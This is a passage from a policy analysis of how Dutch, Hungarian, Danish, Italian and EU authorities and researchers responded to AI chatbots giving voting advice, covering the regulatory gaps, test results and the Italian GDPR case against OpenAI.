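The ministry takes a similar approach to opinion polls. Democracy Volunteers, a group of election observers, recommended that the media regulator look into how polls are published and that the media be required to report each poll's method, sample size and margin of error. In Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op adviezen aan BZK over de Tweede Kamer verkiezing* (2026), Heerma rejected both ideas, arguing that such choices belong to a free press and that polling companies already describe their methods on their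 websites. The same reasoning would justify leaving StemWijzer alone, but it is much weaker for a chatbot, which has no comparable method to publish.

Another obstacle was that officials were still drafting the Dutch law to implement the AI Act in March. They expected to open it to public consultation soon. Heerma told Bikker that the AI Act treats AI systems used to influence people's votes as high-risk, which subjects them to stricter rules.

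Even if the legislature had acted faster and given an authority full powers under the AI Act before the municipal elections, that authority could not have enforced the high-risk requirements against keus.nl, because they did not yet apply. In February the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expected them to start in 2026 or 2027, depending on EU negotiations, for recruitment systems, which are also on the high-risk list.

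The law may also do less about general-purpose assistants than about purpose-built tools. After describing the high-risk rules, Heerma said that national legislation provided too little basis for regulating the use of "the other AI chatbots" as voting aids, and that the ministry was therefore relying on talks with companies and on raising voters' awareness of the risks. He seems to have expected the high-risk rules to cover tools like keus.nl but not products like ChatGPT. If so, the implementing law would address the smaller part of the problem, since far more people use ChatGPT than ever used keus.nl.

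Heerma said that companies providing the underlying language models are themselves responsible for preventing bias and reducing systemic risks, which in the AI Act means large-scale harms from the most capable models. He said the European Commission's AI Office already supervises this. That is some reassurance about models in general, but this part of the act was written for much larger risks than a wrong list of parties in one Dutch town. In the case of keus.nl, the AI Office supervised the underlying model, but nobody in the Netherlands yet supervised the system that Keus had built on it.

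### What the authorities did instead

Heerma reported on 4 March that the interior ministry had spoken with Anthropic and OpenAI about their responsibility to protect public debate and the election process. He named no other company in connection with chatbots, although the AP's two studies covered products from five companies.

| Company and chatbot | In the AP's October 2025 test | In the AP's March 2026 study | Talks with the ministry that Heerma reported on 4 March |
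|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | About chatbots |
| Anthropic, Claude | No | Yes | About chatbots |
| Google, Gemini | Yes | Yes | About its online platforms |
| xAI, Grok | Yes | Yes | None named |
| Mistral, Le Chat | Yes | Yes | None named |

Heerma said that OpenAI and Anthropic would stay in contact about reliable election information, but did not say that either had agreed to change anything. By contrast, Google confirmed in talks on 17 February an existing agreement that its search engine would refer people to elkestemtelt.nl, the government's election website. The ministry could ask the chatbot companies for the same commitment, and anyone could check whether they kept it by asking their chatbots a few questions.

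The ministry also has a voluntary arrangement with X, Meta, TikTok, Google and Snapchat, which give priority to its reports of harmful election content. The ministry used it twice around the parliamentary election, once with X and once with Meta. The arrangement gives the ministry no power to have anything removed, and the ministry reports only threats to the organisation, conduct or integrity of the vote, not, for example, false claims about what parties promise. The arrangement would be of little use against chatbots even if OpenAI joined, because a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, which outsiders do not see, rather than a post that stays up until someone removes it.

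Heerma's advice to parties has the same weakness. He told Bikker that parties that find mistakes in a voting aid should contact its provider themselves. A party in Tilburg could open keus.nl, see the parties from Elburg and complain to Keus. But it cannot see what ChatGPT told thousands of individual voters in Tilburg, and if it asks ChatGPT the same question, it may get a different answer.

Voters got general warnings about AI-generated voting aids. The electoral council, the Kiesraad, asked municipalities in its newsletter to tell residents about the risks. The association of Dutch municipalities, the VNG, joined the AP in strongly advising against the aids. Heerma said he was drawing attention to their limitations in his own messages about the election, and he recommended following debates, reading party programmes and talking to other people as well.

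The Kiesraad's part was modest even though these were the first elections in which it had a central role in instructing, assessing and supporting the municipalities that ran them. Its new powers covered the running of the election, such as the procedure for establishing the result, but not the advice that voters received before voting.

On 10 December 2025 the ACM, the Dutch Digital Services Coordinator, asked the relevant very large online platforms and search engines to share their internal evaluations of the October 2025 election and to publish a public version, as the Commission's election guidelines recommend. According to Heerma, all of them responded, though some said their evaluation was still under way. The request left out ChatGPT because the Commission did not designate it until August 2026.

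This was a loss, because OpenAI has information that outsiders cannot get from a voter profile test. The company could work out roughly how many Dutch users asked for voting advice in the last week, how often ChatGPT declined, and which parties it recommended when it did not decline. The ministry would have learned more about the size of the problem from even a partial answer than from either of the AP's studies. When Bikker asked how many people had used the tools that had been in the news, Heerma said he had no information on this and referred her to the websites.

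During the municipal campaign, the ACM concentrated on social media. Its review of both elections, *Terugblik op de invulling van de Digital Services Coordinator (DSC) rol*, describes talks with very large platforms and search engines about risks such as threats and intimidation aimed at local politicians. The ACM also worked through the VNG and a support centre for local parties to explain what rights the Digital Services Act gives them. The review does not cover chatbots.

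The ACM received only two reports about online problems in the municipal elections, after handling 26 in the parliamentary election, and saw no sign that online platforms had endangered the vote. This is weak evidence about voting advice, because the ACM stresses that it relies heavily on outside reports, and people are unlikely to report bad advice from a chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot because they do not know the local parties will not notice if it leaves one out.

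Heerma described an "election table" at which several ministries, the security services' partners in election protection, the national cyber security centre, the ACM, the AP, municipalities and the Kiesraad meet before each election to prepare for risks. He also wanted to exchange information more regularly with the ACM, the AP and the Commissariaat voor de Media, the media regulator that is due to supervise part of the EU's rules on political advertising.

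Such meetings can stop a warning from getting lost between organisations, which matters when only a few days remain. The participants could also have used them to divide up the work, with the Kiesraad supplying candidate lists, the AP running the tests and the ministry taking the results to the companies. But none of them had the power to make a company correct its voting advice, so everything they did before 18 March depended on voters taking notice or companies cooperating.

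### The promise of further study

In March Heerma had told Bikker that he was examining whether the state could and should help guarantee reliable, understandable and transparent voting aids, and within what limits. He intended to report on this in his evaluation of the municipal elections, which followed on 2 July in Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026). Heerma wrote that voters had used AI voting aids more often and that the government's role needed to be clearer. He was therefore studying how to anchor democratic values more firmly in AI applications, with help from experts and organisations such as the AP.

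This left the question from March unanswered, although Heerma recorded his promise to Bikker as fulfilled. The subject had also become much broader, shifting from voting aids to democratic values in AI applications. A study of voting aids could have produced a short list of requirements, such as naming every party on the ballot and showing where each position comes from, but the outcome of the broader study is harder to predict. Heerma wanted it to cover opportunities too, including better public debate and wider participation, which is sensible given the evidence that people can learn about politics from chatbots. He set no date for the results.

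Plans against foreign interference were much further along. Heerma was preparing legislation and a new organisation to detect foreign manipulation of information, partly modelled on bodies in France, Sweden and Germany. He promised a progress report by the end of 2026. He had also commissioned six researchers and civil society organisations to test detection methods around the municipal elections, mostly by looking for coordinated fake activity such as bot networks.

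After the parliamentary election, the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe had recommended going further, with a clear legal framework for monitoring the digital environment that included defined mandates and arrangements for coordination between authorities. In its published response, the Ministerie van BZK mentioned only the plans against foreign manipulation. Those plans could help with voting advice in one respect, since foreign disinformation can end up in a language model's answers, as Heerma had acknowledged to Bikker. They would not have helped with keus.nl or the missing local parties, because the advice in those cases could go wrong without any manipulation.

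The next Dutch elections are on 17 March 2027, for the provincial councils, the water boards and the island councils of the Caribbean Netherlands. By then OpenAI will have to comply with the Digital Services Act's additional duties for ChatGPT, so the ACM will be able to include ChatGPT when it next asks designated services to review an election.

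## Hungary and Denmark in 2026: tests by campaigners and universities

On 7 April 2026, five days before Hungary's parliamentary election, the Berlin-based campaign group Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) published evidence that ChatGPT and Gemini often failed to match a voter to the main opposition party even when the voter agreed with it on everything. Liberties has member organisations across the EU. In Denmark, university researchers ran a similar test around that spring's general election. Neither Liberties nor the researchers had any legal power over the AI companies.

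In the Hungarian election, Fidesz, the party of Viktor Orbán, who had governed for sixteen years, faced Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which had risen quickly since 2024. Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats, according to Political Capital, a research institute in Budapest.

### Two hundred answers about one election

Liberties built its five invented voters from a draft questionnaire of Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application. Each voter held exactly the positions of one of the five parties with a national list. The researchers pasted these positions into the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini on 23 and 24 March. Half of the prompts asked whom the user should vote for, and half asked what percentage of the user's views matched each party. The researchers repeated each combination of voter, assistant and question ten times, which produced 200 answers. Voksmonitor had not yet opened to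 the public, so neither assistant could have looked up the party positions there.

Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), the preliminary report, covers the profiles of the two leading parties. These are the results when the user asked for voting advice:

| Profile | Assistant | Right party came first | Tisza mentioned at all | Parties not standing mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
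| Tisza | ChatGPT | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tisza | Gemini | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fidesz | ChatGPT | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Fidesz | Gemini | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The full report followed in July. It found that ChatGPT failed to recommend Tisza 90 percent of the time, according to GMX's *AI chatbots give 'inaccurate and unreliable' voting advice*. Marton (2026), in *Ga ChatGPT valgvinnerens politikk*, likewise reports at most one success in ten. This differs from the April figure by a single answer, perhaps a borderline one that the researchers reclassified. Across both assistants, 96 percent of answers in the full report mentioned parties that were not on the national ballot.

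The most harmful result for Tisza supporters was that ChatGPT named the Democratic Coalition (DK) instead of Tisza as the closest match in half of its answers to the Tisza profile. Polls put DK, a small opposition party, well below the 5 percent needed to enter parliament. DK did miss the threshold, so anyone who followed this advice would have given their list vote to a party that won no seats.

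Ten repetitions is a small sample. If ChatGPT's true rate of recognising the Tisza profile had been 20 percent, it would still have scored zero out of ten about one time in nine. The contrast between the parties is harder to attribute to chance. If Gemini had been equally good at recognising both profiles, a gap as wide as one against ten would appear about once in 8,000 tries. For ChatGPT's gap of zero against five, the figure is about three in 100, which is only suggestive. Both calculations account only for randomness in the answers. Each party had one profile, and wording the same beliefs differently might have changed the results.

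Liberties also slightly overstated its findings. The summary of the preliminary report describes the Fidesz profile as "consistently identified", but ChatGPT identified it only half the time. In *2026 Hungarian Elections and AI*, the group's article for the general public, Arning (2026) wrote that the AI models gave clear voting advice only to the Fidesz profile, but this was true only of Gemini. ChatGPT gave neither profile an explicit recommendation.

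### Percentages without a calculation

When the researchers asked for percentages, ChatGPT never gave Tisza a score, although it scored several parties that were not standing. The table shows how often each party with a national list received any score at all:

| Party | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Fidesz | 90% | 95% |
| DK | 90% | 100% |
| Mi Hazánk (radical right) | 70% | 45% |
| MKKP (satirical) | 5% | 40% |
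| Tisza | 0% | 90% |

Given the same prompt with the Fidesz profile, ChatGPT put the match with the Socialist party, MSZP, at 25 to 35 percent in one answer and 60 to 70 percent in another. A formula such as EU&I's would have returned the same number both times. Gemini sometimes placed almost all the opposition parties at the same distance from the Fidesz profile, despite large differences between them.

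Liberties concluded that neither assistant was comparing the user's views with the parties' positions item by item. The evidence supports this, at least for ChatGPT, since small factual errors could not move one party's score by 35 points. A percentage is therefore arguably worse than a plain recommendation, because it looks like the result of a calculation that probably never happened.

Gemini's results also depended on the form of the question. It gave Tisza a percentage in 90 percent of answers, but in the voting advice test it put the party first for only one in ten Tisza voters. A regulator that tried only one kind of prompt could easily miss such a fault.

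### Refusals followed by advice

Both assistants often began by saying that they could not tell the user how to vote or could not calculate an exact match, then compared the parties in detail and pointed out which ones fitted best. In *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, a summary of the full report, Simon argues that the careful opening may even make the advice more persuasive. This is plausible but remains a guess, because Liberties did not show the answers to any voters.

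A regulator counting refusals would have judged these products safer than they were. In the voting advice test, ChatGPT avoided explicit recommendations but still directed Tisza supporters to DK. The AP had asked companies to prevent their chatbots from giving voting advice, and a company could claim to have done so by adding a one-sentence disclaimer at the top of each answer. An order would have to specify what may follow that disclaimer, for example by forbidding chatbots to rank parties by how well they fit the user.

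Simon also criticises the assistants for paying almost no attention to tactical voting, local contests or possible coalitions. The criticism is fair in the case of the party DK, because the threshold for entering parliament mattered a great deal to anyone who wanted a change of government. But Voksmonitor and similar tools leave out the same things, so Liberties holds the assistants to a higher standard than the tools it recommends instead.

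### An old picture of the parties

In the newspaper Népszava, Rónay (2026), in *Orbán Viktor felé terelte a magyarokat a mesterséges intelligencia*, suggests that outdated information more likely explains the results than a bias in favour of Orbán, though they could look like one. The assistants could draw on some fifteen years of government statements, press articles and analysis about Fidesz, but far less material about Tisza. Parties that were no longer standing also appeared often in the results, which fits this explanation well. Arning likewise saw no sign of deliberate bias.

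But missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. Gemini mentioned Tisza in seven of ten answers to the Tisza profile, so it had some information about the party, but it put Tisza first only once. According to GMX, the full report suggests moderation systems and weak processing of Hungarian as other possible causes.

A separate test by Lakmusz, a Hungarian fact-checking site, makes a general bias towards Fidesz less likely. A few days before the vote, its journalists asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok questions that contained campaign messages, such as whom to vote for if one did not want Brussels to take away certain pension payments. Lakmusz's *Before and after the Hungarian elections* reports that Grok repeated false or misleading parts of Fidesz's messages in five of eight answers, Gemini in half, and ChatGPT and Copilot in none. With Tisza's messages, Copilot made errors in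 five answers, and the others made one mistake each.

ChatGPT therefore did best at handling false campaign claims and worst at recognising a Tisza voter, in tests run in Hungary within about three weeks of each other. A single score for "political reliability" would hide this difference. An authority testing assistants before an election needs to decide which of these abilities to test, and probably has to test both.

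### The Danish study: candidates as voters

The Danish researchers, led by Stephanie Brandl of the University of Copenhagen, work with the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society (CAISA). They collected their data in February and March 2026. *Researchers*, the University of Copenhagen's press release about their research brief, lists models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families.

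In the first experiment, the models took positions on statements from Danish candidate tests, which let voters compare their answers with those of individual candidates. The researchers placed the models on two scales, one for economic policy and one from libertarian to authoritarian. All the models were in the centre or left of it, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

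The second experiment resembles the AP's and Liberties' tests more closely. The researchers built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked the chatbots to recommend a party. The chatbots recommended three parties disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre and the economically liberal Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. The university gives no percentages for this pattern, so the size of the distortion cannot be compared with the results from the Netherlands or Hungary.

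Even without percentages, the Danish results cast doubt on the explanations that seemed to fit elsewhere. Venstre is one of Denmark's oldest parties and has supplied several prime ministers, so a shortage of text about it can hardly explain why some models overlooked it. The Moderates were a new party in 2022 and stand in the centre, so they should have been at a disadvantage on both counts if chatbots favoured established parties and those at the ends of the spectrum. The parties that chatbots favour or overlook seem to differ by country, and a regulator cannot predict them from another country's test.

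The results of the two experiments also differ. The models' own answers put them near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, but neither party is among the three they recommended too often, and one of those three is well to the right. Researchers often measure bias only from the models' own answers. Kurtulus and Kruspe (2025), for instance, had ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek respond to the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's main voting advice application, for the 2025 federal election. Such tests are easy to repeat, and these two researchers published their code and prompts. But the Danish results suggest that a model's own answers are a poor guide to the parties it will recommend.

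### What each design can establish

Liberties had the clearer standard for a correct answer because its profiles copied the parties' positions, so a perfect assistant would have named the right party every time. The Danish test used real candidates, who may disagree with their party on several statements and come closer to a neighbouring party, so some of the "errors" it found could be reasonable advice. But real people do hold such mixed views, and a test with many candidates does not depend on a single list of beliefs for each party.

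The studies also tested different layers of the technology. Liberties used the websites that a Hungarian voter would use, with a Hungarian internet connection and language setting. Brandl and her colleagues gave the models no background information, so the models relied on what they had learned in training. This method helps an authority that supervises models to locate faults in the model itself, but it leaves out whatever a voter's app adds.

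Some of the Danish results will be easier to check later because they come from Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, which developers release for download. Another researcher can run the same versions next year, but nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the free version of ChatGPT from 23 March 2026. Liberties archived every answer, which proves what ChatGPT wrote that day but not whether OpenAI has since fixed the problem.

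Neither design covers users with long chat histories. Liberties started a clean session for each prompt, which makes the answers comparable. A real user's history might help, if it shows that they follow Hungarian politics closely, or it might push the advice towards views they expressed months ago. Only the companies have the data to find out, and the Digital Services Act sets the rules on researchers' access to such data.

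People may also phrase their questions differently from testers. In June 2026 the media regulator of North Rhine-Westphalia, the Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, published *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner*, which examines whether people looking for political information type keywords or full questions, and how often chatbots then search the web. This kind of research would let testers replace lists of opinions with prompts that resemble real ones.

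Fratzscher (2026), in *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen*, a paper from the German economic research institute DIW, compared what five chatbots wrote about the next governments of Germany and the state of Saxony-Anhalt, without using voter profiles. For just under half of the economic and social indicators, SuperGrok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, rated the far-right AfD as the most effective future government. The other four gave very different assessments. There is no agreed correct answer about who would govern best, but Fratzscher could examine the sources, and SuperGrok relied mostly on material from the AfD itself. He takes this as a sign of conscious and perhaps intentional distortion. The sources are skewed, but a badly designed search tool could also cause that, and determining the cause would require xAI's internal instructions and training records,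 which outside testers cannot demand.

### Why outsiders did the work, and who responded

Anyone with a laptop and a free account can run 200 prompts, and no authority in either country was specifically tasked with doing so. Liberties also had a campaign to support, and announced that it would use the study to push for strict enforcement of the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. Its interest in finding problems is a reason to read its summaries with care, but it published its prompts and settings, so others can repeat the test.

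AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, an earlier study of chatbots around the 2024 German state elections, reports that the organisation's research led to substantially more reliable safeguards against election misinformation in Microsoft's Copilot in German. AlgorithmWatch could not investigate other chatbots as thoroughly because it had poor access to data. Microsoft cooperated voluntarily, and another company could have ignored the same findings.

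Arning explains that Liberties released part of its results early because of the Hungarian election. The companies had only five days to respond before the vote, fewer than after the AP's warning in October. The University of Copenhagen presented its findings after Danes had voted. Simon mentions no reaction from a Hungarian regulator, and the university mentions none from a Danish one.

Liberties had mainly addressed EU institutions. MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026) reports that the July study called for general-purpose assistants to count as very large online search engines. The Commission gave ChatGPT that designation six weeks later. Lawyers had been debating the step since at least February, so the timing does not prove that the study influenced it.

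Just before the American midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong.

Nobody knows how many Hungarians asked for such advice, and Liberties does not claim that the assistants affected the result. Tisza won by a wide margin despite them. The group is concerned about closer elections, where misdirecting a few undecided voters could matter.

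### When the regulator may not be independent

In April 2026, a Hungarian national authority with the power to order corrections would have worked under a government that was seeking re-election and had great influence over public institutions. Observers from the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe found that voters had a real choice but that the system gave the ruling party advantages, according to Lakmusz. Daily News Hungary reported that a coalition of Hungarian civil society groups wrote of "systemic inequalities". Public television interviewed Magyar three days after the election, and Lakmusz called it unprecedented in living memory for the broadcaster to invite a leading politician from outside Fidesz.

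Fidesz also had a direct interest in AI regulation. EDMO, the European network of fact-checkers and disinformation researchers, found that the party's campaign had used AI-driven disinformation to a degree not yet seen in any other EU country.

If a Hungarian media or electoral authority led by Fidesz loyalists had been able to order changes to ChatGPT, it could have ignored the missing Tisza recommendations, which hurt the opposition. It could also have ordered a correction of every answer that misstated a Fidesz policy while ignoring mistakes about Tisza. Each correction would have been accurate. Limiting an authority to factual errors, which looked like a good solution to the false party lists in the Netherlands, therefore offers little protection if the authority can choose which errors to pursue.

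This difficulty remains after the change of government. Political Capital points out that Tisza has 141 seats, more than the 133 it needs to amend the constitution. It could reshape the supervisory bodies in its turn.

Giving the power to the European Commission would avoid relying on a national government, but the Commission was a subject of the Hungarian campaign. Lakmusz's pension question to the chatbots came from a message about what Brussels would supposedly take away. If the Commission had ordered OpenAI to mention Tisza more often in the last week of the campaign, Fidesz could have presented this as foreign interference, and some voters would have believed it. Rules that apply in every member state and are fixed well before a campaign would be easier to defend. For example, a duty to name all the parties on the ballot would have helped Tisza without any official having to mention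 the party.

### The proposal for "democratic-impact systems"

Liberties wants more than a rule on party lists. Simon, who heads the group's work on technology and rights, would let an assistant advise individual voters only once its answers are highly accurate and consistent, its method is open and its provider can be held to account. Until then, Simon wants assistants to refer people to official election sites and trusted voting advice applications. The group also wants regulators to close the gap between the Digital Services Act and the AI Act by treating AI systems that can influence how people vote as "democratic-impact systems".

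This idea is attractive because it regulates a product by its effect and not its label, so a company could not escape the duties by saying that it built its assistant for homework and recipes. But many systems can influence a vote, including one that summarises the news or explains a tax plan. Without a narrower definition, the duties would cover nearly every assistant, and companies might respond by blocking political questions. In Tech Policy Press, Erikson argues instead for keeping chatbot advice accessible while reducing its harms. These include the risk that advertisers could influence the advice, which neither the Hungarian nor the Danish study tested.

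The proposed standards would also need numerical thresholds. Consistency alone is easy to achieve and of little use, since an assistant that sent every Tisza supporter to DK would be perfectly consistent. For accuracy, a regulator could reasonably require an assistant to recognise nearly all profiles that copy a party's positions exactly, which ChatGPT and Gemini would both have failed to do in March 2026.

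Referring voters to better tools works only when those tools are available. When Liberties ran its tests, less than three weeks before the election, Voksmonitor was still closed to the public. An assistant that followed the proposal could have sent a Hungarian voter to the official election site, but not to Voksmonitor's comparison of the parties.

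## Italy's case against OpenAI: what data protection law reaches

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered OpenAI under the GDPR to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Italians could not use ChatGPT again until late April, after OpenAI had changed the product. The order was binding, unlike the Dutch warnings and the Hungarian report, which the companies were free to ignore. A conversation about how to vote contains plenty of personal data, but most of the faults that testers found in 2025 and 2026 are not data protection faults.

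### From a software bug to a €15 million fine

The case began with a bug on 20 March 2023, when some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's chats. The bug may also have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details, and the Garante said 440 Italians were at risk. It used the incident to examine the whole product. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the investigation, lists its original objections: OpenAI had not properly told people it was training models on their data, had no legal basis for doing so, and did not check users' ages, and ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about people.

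On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend its order if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by the end of the month. The company had to explain the training to users and non-users, let both object to it, ask users their age, and let people correct or delete false information about themselves. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the seven conditions, though it was still researching how to correct false information. ChatGPT then returned to Italy. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* mentions a new form that let people in the EU opt out of having OpenAI train on their data. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary otherwise sceptical of GDPR enforcement against AI companies, says these changes came "because a regulator forced the issue".

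The fine took far longer:

| Step | Date | Time since the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Garante restricts ChatGPT | 30 March 2023 | 10 days |
| ChatGPT returns with changes | 28 April 2023 | 39 days |
| Garante decides on the fine | 2 November 2024 | 19 months |
| Court suspends the fine | 21 March 2025 | 24 months |
| Court annuls the fine | 18 March 2026 | 36 months |

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6 percent of its worldwide turnover in 2023, and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in Italian media. The largest part, €9 million, was for the missing legal basis, the poor information and the lack of age checks. Another €320,000 was for failing to notify the Garante of the bug. The remaining €5.68 million was for starting an earlier information campaign, one of the nine conditions, without first agreeing its content with the Garante. The objection about false information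 is the closest to the problem with voting advice, but it added nothing to the fine because the Garante passed it on to the Irish authority.

Ten days is fast enough to act within an election campaign. But OpenAI needed another four weeks to make fairly simple changes to its notices and forms, and Italians could not use ChatGPT for anything during that time. If the AP had issued a similar order instead of its October 2025 warning, ChatGPT would probably have been offline on polling day. That would have stopped its bad voting advice, but also cut off people who only wanted a party programme explained or needed help with a job application.

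### Why a court annulled the fine

The Rome court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the fine and the campaign order without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. It based its decision on the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante no longer had the authority to decide the case.

Under the GDPR, a company that handles the data of people in several EU countries deals mainly with a lead supervisory authority, in the country of its main EU establishment. Authorities in other affected countries take part in the lead authority's decisions but cannot normally issue their own. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so each national authority can act against it separately.

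OpenAI was in that position when the bug occurred. It founded an Irish subsidiary four days later, on 24 March 2023, and the Irish Data Protection Commission recognised this as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before that date, and sent Ireland only the continuing ones. The court rejected this distinction. It held that a case must move to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made its final decision. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body in which the national authorities cooperate. Other authorities with open cases against OpenAI had sent their files to Dublin.

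Lawyers disagree about what happens to the old infringements. ADVANT Nctm, a law firm, presumes in *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) that the Irish authority will take them up. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that it can, because its jurisdiction over OpenAI comes from an establishment that did not exist when the company launched ChatGPT. Their argument is hard to answer in the case of the bug, because OpenAI's 72-hour deadline to notify a regulator passed on 23 March, one day before it founded the Irish subsidiary.

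This matters more for newcomers than for the voting advice that ChatGPT gives today, because OpenAI now has an Irish establishment. A company could launch an assistant during a campaign without an EU office, then open one before any authority had reached a final decision. National authorities could still restrict the assistant quickly, as the Garante did at the start of 2025 with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that had gained millions of downloads within days, according to Garante (2026). But if other courts follow the one in Rome, the company might never have to pay a fine for what it did during the campaign.

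The Rome judgment may not be final. In June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, according to the trade publication PPC Land. As of November, the case timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* listed no appeal.

### What the GDPR covers in a conversation about voting

Suppose a woman in Utrecht tells ChatGPT that she wants less immigration and a higher tax on wealth, and asks which party she should vote for. Her views are data about her political opinions, which Article 9 of the GDPR protects more strictly than most other data. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' leaflet on campaign rules, *Wettelijke regels voor politieke reclame*, explains that the law forbids processing such data, with a few exceptions. Explicit consent is the exception most likely to help OpenAI. In the Italian case, the company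 used its contract with users as the legal basis for providing ChatGPT and its legitimate interests as the basis for training its models, but neither is among the exceptions in Article 9.

The woman does not give explicit consent by typing her views. Explicit consent means agreeing to a stated use of the data, and she has only asked a question about parties. OpenAI told the Garante that ChatGPT had warned users since its launch not to share sensitive information, and had also informed them that it was not intended to give advice. When a voter asks ChatGPT for a recommendation and it gives one, both the request and the answer go against these warnings.

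A data protection authority could therefore try to make OpenAI get explicit consent before ChatGPT gives personal voting advice. Without consent, ChatGPT would have to decline, which is close to what the AP asked for in October 2025. But a voter who clicked "I agree" would get the same recommendation as before, whether it was good or bad. The rule would also do little for someone who asks for the best party in Waalwijk without stating any opinions.

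The GDPR is more useful for controlling what happens to the woman's views afterwards. An assistant with a memory may store them and use them months later, when she asks about something in the news. She has a right to see what OpenAI holds about her and, in many circumstances, to make the company delete it. Article 5 also forbids companies from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Tailoring another answer about the election to her views may well be compatible, but using them to choose advertisements is much harder to defend.

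In the Italian case, OpenAI argued that it did not process data to sell services, show advertisements or profile people. But it later announced, in the summer of 2026, that companies would be able to advertise in ChatGPT across Europe, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). If OpenAI used the woman's opinions to show her an advertisement for a conservative newspaper, it would need her explicit consent. Without that consent, an authority could order it to stop without judging any of ChatGPT's political answers.

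### False statements about candidates and parties

The accuracy principle in Article 5 requires companies to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct mistakes. If ChatGPT's answer to the woman includes a false claim that a named candidate was convicted of fraud, that claim is inaccurate personal data about the candidate. The Garante took the same approach in 2023, when it objected to false information about people in ChatGPT's answers.

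The remedy may not suit a candidate, though. OpenAI told the Garante that it tries to correct such errors by training the model further and, if that fails, uses a filter to keep the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. This may be a relief for a private citizen, but disappearing from ChatGPT in the last week of a campaign is also a problem for a candidate. The GDPR also normally gives a company up to a month to respond to a request for correction.

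The GDPR protects living people, not organisations, so it generally does not cover false statements about a party's programme. Its accuracy principle applies if ChatGPT wrongly claims that Geert Wilders wants to abolish the mortgage interest deduction, but generally not if ChatGPT makes the same claim about his party, the PVV, even though that mistake misleads the voter just as much.

Most of the failures in the Dutch and Hungarian tests were of this second kind. Keus.nl listed parties from the wrong town, general-purpose assistants left out local parties, and ChatGPT directed Tisza supporters to DK. The GDPR protects voters' data well but does little for the quality of the advice, because a company could make all these errors while handling every user's data lawfully.

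One argument for extending data protection law further is that a recommendation is partly a statement about the voter. "The PVV fits you best" describes her as well as the party. If she agrees with the CDA on every issue and not with the PVV, the statement is false, and she could argue that it is inaccurate data about her. This could work for the exact matches that the AP tested, but it is much weaker in ordinary cases, where the best match depends on the formula used to calculate it. She would also have to discover that the advice was wrong, and correcting her data would not help the next voter. The Garante objected to false descriptions of people, so the Italian case offers little support for this broader reading.

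Article 22 probably does not apply either. It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as an automatic refusal of credit. A recommendation to vote for the PVV has no legal effect, and the voter can ignore it.

The best argument that Article 22 covers voting advice comes from the EU Court of Justice, which held in the SCHUFA case in 2023 that a credit score can itself be a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A voter may rely just as heavily on ChatGPT, but she makes the decision herself, whereas in SCHUFA the lender used the score to decide about the applicant. Even if Article 22 did apply, its main safeguards, such as the right to have a human review the decision, would suit voting advice poorly, because few people would want an OpenAI employee to check which party they should vote for.

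### How another authority could act before an election

Under the lead authority rule, the AP could not normally order OpenAI to change how it handles Dutch voters' political opinions. It would have to work through the Irish Data Protection Commission. The French authority would lead a case about Mistral's Le Chat.

Germany, France, Spain and Italy have all expressed concerns about Ireland's enforcement record, PPC Land reports, but the Irish authority has sometimes acted quickly on AI. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and by September X had agreed to stop permanently, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. In June it had persuaded Meta to postpone a similar plan, and the pause lasted almost a year. Both cases were about training data, which the GDPR clearly covers, so they do not show that the Irish authority would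 act as fast over chats about a Dutch municipal election, where it would have to rely on the AP to explain why the case mattered.

The GDPR makes an exception for cases that substantially affect people in only one country. A national election seems to qualify, but OpenAI could reply that it handles political opinions the same way throughout the EU. The national authority must also inform the lead authority, which then has three weeks to decide whether to take over the case. Both of the AP's studies came out too close to polling day to allow for those three weeks.

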